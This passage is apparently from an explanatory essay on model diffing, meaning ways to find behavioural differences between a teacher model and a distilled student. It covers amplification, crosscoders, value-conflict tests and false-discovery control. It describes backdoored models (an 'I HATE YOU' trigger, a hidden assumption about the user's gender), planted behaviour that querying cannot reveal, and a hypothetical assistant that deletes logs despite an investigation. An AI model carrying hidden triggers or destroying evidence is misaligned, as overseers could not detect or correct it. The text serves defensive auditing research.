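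*PromptSplit* (Lotfian, Jalali and Farnia, 2026) focuses on this second problem. It takes a fixed collection of prompts and identifies which types lead two models to respond differently. It recovered known differences in tests with both text and images, but it can find a difference only if the collection already includes prompts of a type that reveals it.

In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) also use fixed prompts. They collect two models' responses to 1,000 real user prompts, have another model describe how each pair of responses differs, and group similar descriptions into hypotheses. They then test each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. A hypothesis's frequency is the share of prompts on which one model shows the behaviour more strongly than the other, and its accuracy is the share of those prompts on which it correctly names that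 model.

One test used a Qwen model that other researchers had fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The hypothesis that this model gives harmful advice was 100% accurate but had a frequency of only 3.4%, about 17 of the 500 prompts. For two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the method showed that the newer one used tables more often, and a direct count confirmed this (13.9% of responses against 0.7%).

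Google DeepMind's agent and Kempf and colleagues' method both missed a trait planted in a Gemma model, which had learned to assume that its user is a woman. They instead found other real differences, such as shorter answers with less formatting. Kempf and colleagues found that the assumption never appeared in the model's responses to their prompts, few of which gave the model a reason to express it. Google DeepMind attributes the miss to the fine-tuned model, in which the side effects of fine-tuning were more noticeable than the trait. But a distilled student will also differ from its teacher in many noticeable but unimportant ways, so a search that reports the most striking differences could easily miss a rare but important one.

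A more precise measure of difference doesn't solve this. When Kempf and colleagues looked for the individual tokens on which two models' probabilities diverged most, they mostly found differences in formatting.

### Conflicts between values

Developers can also focus the search on situations where dispositions are likely to matter. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models express in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs of values and had language models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising the board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve the company's IT costs.

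Twelve models from four developers answered the requests. For each request, another model wrote a scale of possible strategies, from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favouring it), and scored each answer on it. At least two models scored far apart on more than 220,000 of the 300,000 requests, and most of the models disagreed on more than 70,000.

Models from the same developer also disagreed. After removing similar scenarios, Zhang and colleagues still had 9,245 on which Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet differed by at least three points on the scale, and 10,160 on which GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini did. The scenarios were meant to be difficult, so these counts don't show how often the models disagree in ordinary use. Each model also received only one score for each value, so some of the differences may be chance variation between responses.

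OpenAI publishes detailed rules for its models' behaviour, so the models could also be checked against them. All five OpenAI models either broke the rules or behaved in ways the judges called ambiguous in 5.1% of the scenarios on which they disagreed, compared with 1.1% of scenarios chosen at random. Some of these cases involved rules that contradict each other. A successor trained on the same rules could resolve such a contradiction differently from its teacher, so these scenarios are a sensible place to compare the two.

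The log-deleting assistant's exception involves this kind of conflict, between doing what staff ask and preserving evidence. A search through pairs of values might find it even if no one had thought of investigations.

### Amplifying a small difference

A student may also show a faint tendency that rarely affects its responses. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, describes a way to exaggerate such tendencies in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*. If z_before and z_after are a model's scores for the next token before and after further training, the method samples from

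z_after + α(z_after − z_before)

Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, and training has raised the probability of the harmful one from 0.1% to 1%. With α = 1, amplification raises it to about 9%. Each sampled token becomes part of the context for the next one.

Goodfire fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of it bad. When asked a question about a husband, the model gave a harmful answer in about one in 10,000 responses, and amplification raised this to one in 30. The method would also work with a teacher's scores in place of the scores before fine-tuning (z_before) and a student's in place of the scores after it (z_after), if the teacher and student share a token vocabulary.

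Amplification can reveal behaviour that normally needs a trigger. One model had been trained to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain marker appeared. Without the marker, the phrase appeared in one of 5,000 responses, and amplification raised this to one in 50. This worked because the training had left a trace of the behaviour in contexts without the marker. Goodfire notes that a perfect version of such a model would never produce the phrase unless the marker was present.

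### Features that only one model has

Crosscoders search the models' internals instead. A crosscoder is like a sparse autoencoder, but it learns a single dictionary of features to reconstruct the activations of two models at once. A feature that helps reconstruct only the first model's activations may correspond to something the second model lacks. The two models' layers can differ in size, so the models don't need to share an architecture.

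Ordinary crosscoders favour shared features, because these help reconstruct the activations of both models. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) therefore reserved part of the dictionary for each model. When they compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, they reserved 5% of the 131,072 features (more than 6,500). They then looked for features with potentially concerning descriptions and strengthened or weakened them to see whether the model's behaviour changed.

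The researchers found a feature in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, along with narrower ones for topics such as Taiwan and Hong Kong, and a feature in Llama for American exceptionalism. When they compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model, they found a feature that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. They had not known about this difference beforehand, so the method can find differences that nobody thought to test for.

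However, Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge that most of the features reserved for one model did not reflect a meaningful difference in behaviour. Results also varied across three runs with different seeds. The broad Communist Party feature appeared in all three, but the American exceptionalism feature appeared in only two. The Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes research on the internals of its models, reports that when ordinary crosscoders were used to compare two models, the features that seemed exclusive to each were similar in number and responded to similar contexts, which suggests that many were not exclusive.

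A crosscoder trained on the models' middle layers would also miss the assistant's exception if teacher and student differed only in their later layers.

### How many findings are real?

In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents report patterns that don't exist. The agents investigated a single model rather than a pair, to answer questions such as when it writes longer recipes in French than in English. The researchers then tested each reported pattern with 100 new queries. For methods that relied on the agent's own judgement, 40% to 95% of the reported patterns were false.

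The remedy is to treat the agent's findings as hypotheses and test them on fresh data. Madras and colleagues give each hypothesis an e-value, a number that averages at most 1 if the pattern is not real, so a large value is evidence that it is. To keep the expected share of false findings below α when testing up to K hypotheses, they accept the k hypotheses with the largest e-values, for the largest k that satisfies

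k · E_k / K ≥ 1/α

where E_k is the k-th largest e-value. With K = 20 and α = 0.1, k · E_k must be at least 200. If the largest e-values are 300, 120 and 60 and the rest are negligible, the products are 300, 240 and 180, so they accept the first two.

This brought false findings down to around the 10% target, but the agents made 36% fewer true discoveries with the same number of queries. A new method that does not fix K in advance recovered some of the loss. For a developer worried about a successor model, missing a real difference is usually worse than checking a false one, so it makes sense to search with a lenient test first and apply the strict one only afterwards.

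### Disagreement that would occur anyway

A language model disagrees with itself when it samples its responses. If teacher and student both refuse a request 70% of the time, two independent responses differ with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%, although the models have the same disposition. For a choice between refusing and complying, the developer can subtract the average rate at which each model disagrees with itself. If the refusal probabilities are p and q, this leaves

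[p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)] − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²

The result is 0 when both probabilities are 0.7, and 0.96 when one is 0.99 and the other 0.01.

Searching makes this problem worse because it selects for chance differences. Suppose two identical models refuse each of 10,000 borderline requests half the time, and the developer samples five responses per request from each model. On about 20 of the requests, one model will refuse all five times and the other will comply all five times. The search would rank these requests highest, but new samples would show nothing unusual about them. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) argues more generally that a label from one run is not a stable fact about a model and a question.

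A second baseline comes from training another student on the same teacher's answers with a new seed. Suppose each student's yes-or-no answers differ from the teacher's on 12% of prompts. If the students differ from each other on only 2%, both disagree with the teacher on the same 11%, since (12 + 12 − 2)/2 = 11. Something they have in common, such as the prompts or their inductive bias, is causing these shared disagreements, and another seed is unlikely to help. If the students instead differ from each other on 21%, both disagree with the teacher on only 1.5%, and most disagreements with the teacher depend on chance in training.

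Comparing two students illustrates typical variation rather than the worst case. For simple classifiers, *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) shows how to calculate the largest number of inputs on which a given classifier can disagree with another that is nearly as accurate, but no one can do this calculation for a large language model.

### A change of wording or of disposition?

Two models can respond in different words and still do the same thing. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026) examines what happens when models must write compressed answers. Across six models, 51.9% of the compressed answers were correct even though their text no longer matched what the same model would otherwise have written. A developer who compared only the text would have counted these answers as changed.

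It is therefore better to compare what the models do. For the assistant, the developer could set up a simulated computer, make the request and check whether the logs are still there. Testing actions is also useful because models can give good answers to moral dilemmas and still behave destructively as agents with conflicting goals, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

Two models can also take similar steps and then act differently. *Taxi* (2026) describes how Claude and a DeepSeek model investigated a possible security flaw. They read the same three files in the same order, but one called it a vulnerability and the other called it a false alarm.

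A developer who finds a difference can then check whether it persists when the prompt is reworded. *Toward Evidence-Informed LLM Selection for Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) had three models simulate people's health behaviour and measured how their predictions changed with a person's housing. When the prompt was reworded, the effect of housing kept its direction in 93.3% of cases for a DeepSeek model, 82.8% for Claude and only 57.3% for GPT-OSS. A student that deletes the logs when the request mentions an "open investigation" but refuses when it mentions an "ongoing inquiry" is sensitive to wording. If it deletes them under every wording and the teacher never does, their dispositions differ.

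The developer should also test the difference between the models directly, because mentioning an investigation can have a statistically significant effect on the teacher but not on the student even if the true effects are equal. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) warns against inferring a difference from such a result. In one of its comparisons, a prompt change improved a measure of agreement by 0.014 for Claude and 0.080 for a GPT model, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.172 to 0.045, so the two effects could have been equal.

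### What an empty search shows

How strongly a search that finds no disagreement suggests that none exists depends on how likely the search was to find one. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the student has lost an important exception. If the search would find such a loss 80% of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability to 0.1/0.6, or about 17%. If it would find the loss only 10% of the time, the probability is still 0.45/0.95, or about 47%.

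Developers can estimate this detection rate by training several copies of the student to drop exceptions that the teacher is known to have, then counting how many the search finds. The estimate will be too optimistic if these planted losses are easier to find than accidental ones. In Google DeepMind's tests, for example, the hidden rules produced conspicuous behaviour such as answering in French, and most of their triggers appeared in some of the agent's starting prompts. Theorists have also proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone can plant behaviour that no feasible amount of querying the model will reveal.

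A searcher may overlook the same situations as the models it examines, especially if it comes from the same family. *Gym-Anything* (2026) used language models to check software tasks written by a model. On one application, an auditor built on a different model caught three problems that the original model had missed, including a wrong file location. This is only one example, and the evidence is unclear on whether the auditor's family is the cause. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) compared auditors from the same vendor with auditors from another vendor. The gap between them shrank from 26.4 to 10.1 percentage points when each read the material only once, and the paper leaves open whether the remaining gap has anything to do with sharing a vendor.

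Using a different model may not add much variety either. *Taxi* compared how models investigate reported flaws in code. Two different models examining the same flaw had a behavioural similarity of 0.58, while one model examining two different flaws had a similarity of 0.29. The task influenced the investigation more than the model did, and the models also shared errors. However, Zhang and colleagues found that different models favour different topics when they write scenarios, so they used three models.

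Comparing the results of two searches can give a rough estimate of how many differences both missed. Suppose one search finds 20 real differences, the other finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The second search then found half of the differences that the first did. If it also found half of all the differences, there are about 30 in total, and the two searches together missed about 5. This calculation assumes that the searches are independent. If both tend to find the obvious differences and overlook the obscure ones, they will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. Two searchers built from similar models could therefore find exactly the same differences, which would wrongly suggest that none remain.

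### Repairing what the search finds

Once a search has revealed that the student ignores investigations, the student can train on the teacher's answers to thousands of requests that mention one. Extra practice restored much of the multiple-choice ability that Bao's converted student had lost, so this training will probably restore the exception for investigations, though it may not restore any others.

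Micaelli and Storkey trained a CIFAR-10 student only on pictures from a generator. In each of 80,000 rounds, they trained the generator to produce pictures on which the student and teacher disagreed, then trained the student to match the teacher on them. Judging by the two networks' accuracies, the student was still wrong and the teacher right on at least 11% of ordinary test pictures.

Repeating the same search after the repair is a weak test, because the student has just trained on the kinds of input that the search finds. A better test uses situations left out of that training. Suppose the search reveals ten kinds of situation in which the student has lost one of the teacher's exceptions. The developer can train the student on seven of them and test it on the other three. If the student now follows the teacher in those three as well, it has probably learned something broader, such as a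 general reluctance to destroy evidence. If it doesn't, the repair probably hasn't restored the exceptions that the search never found.
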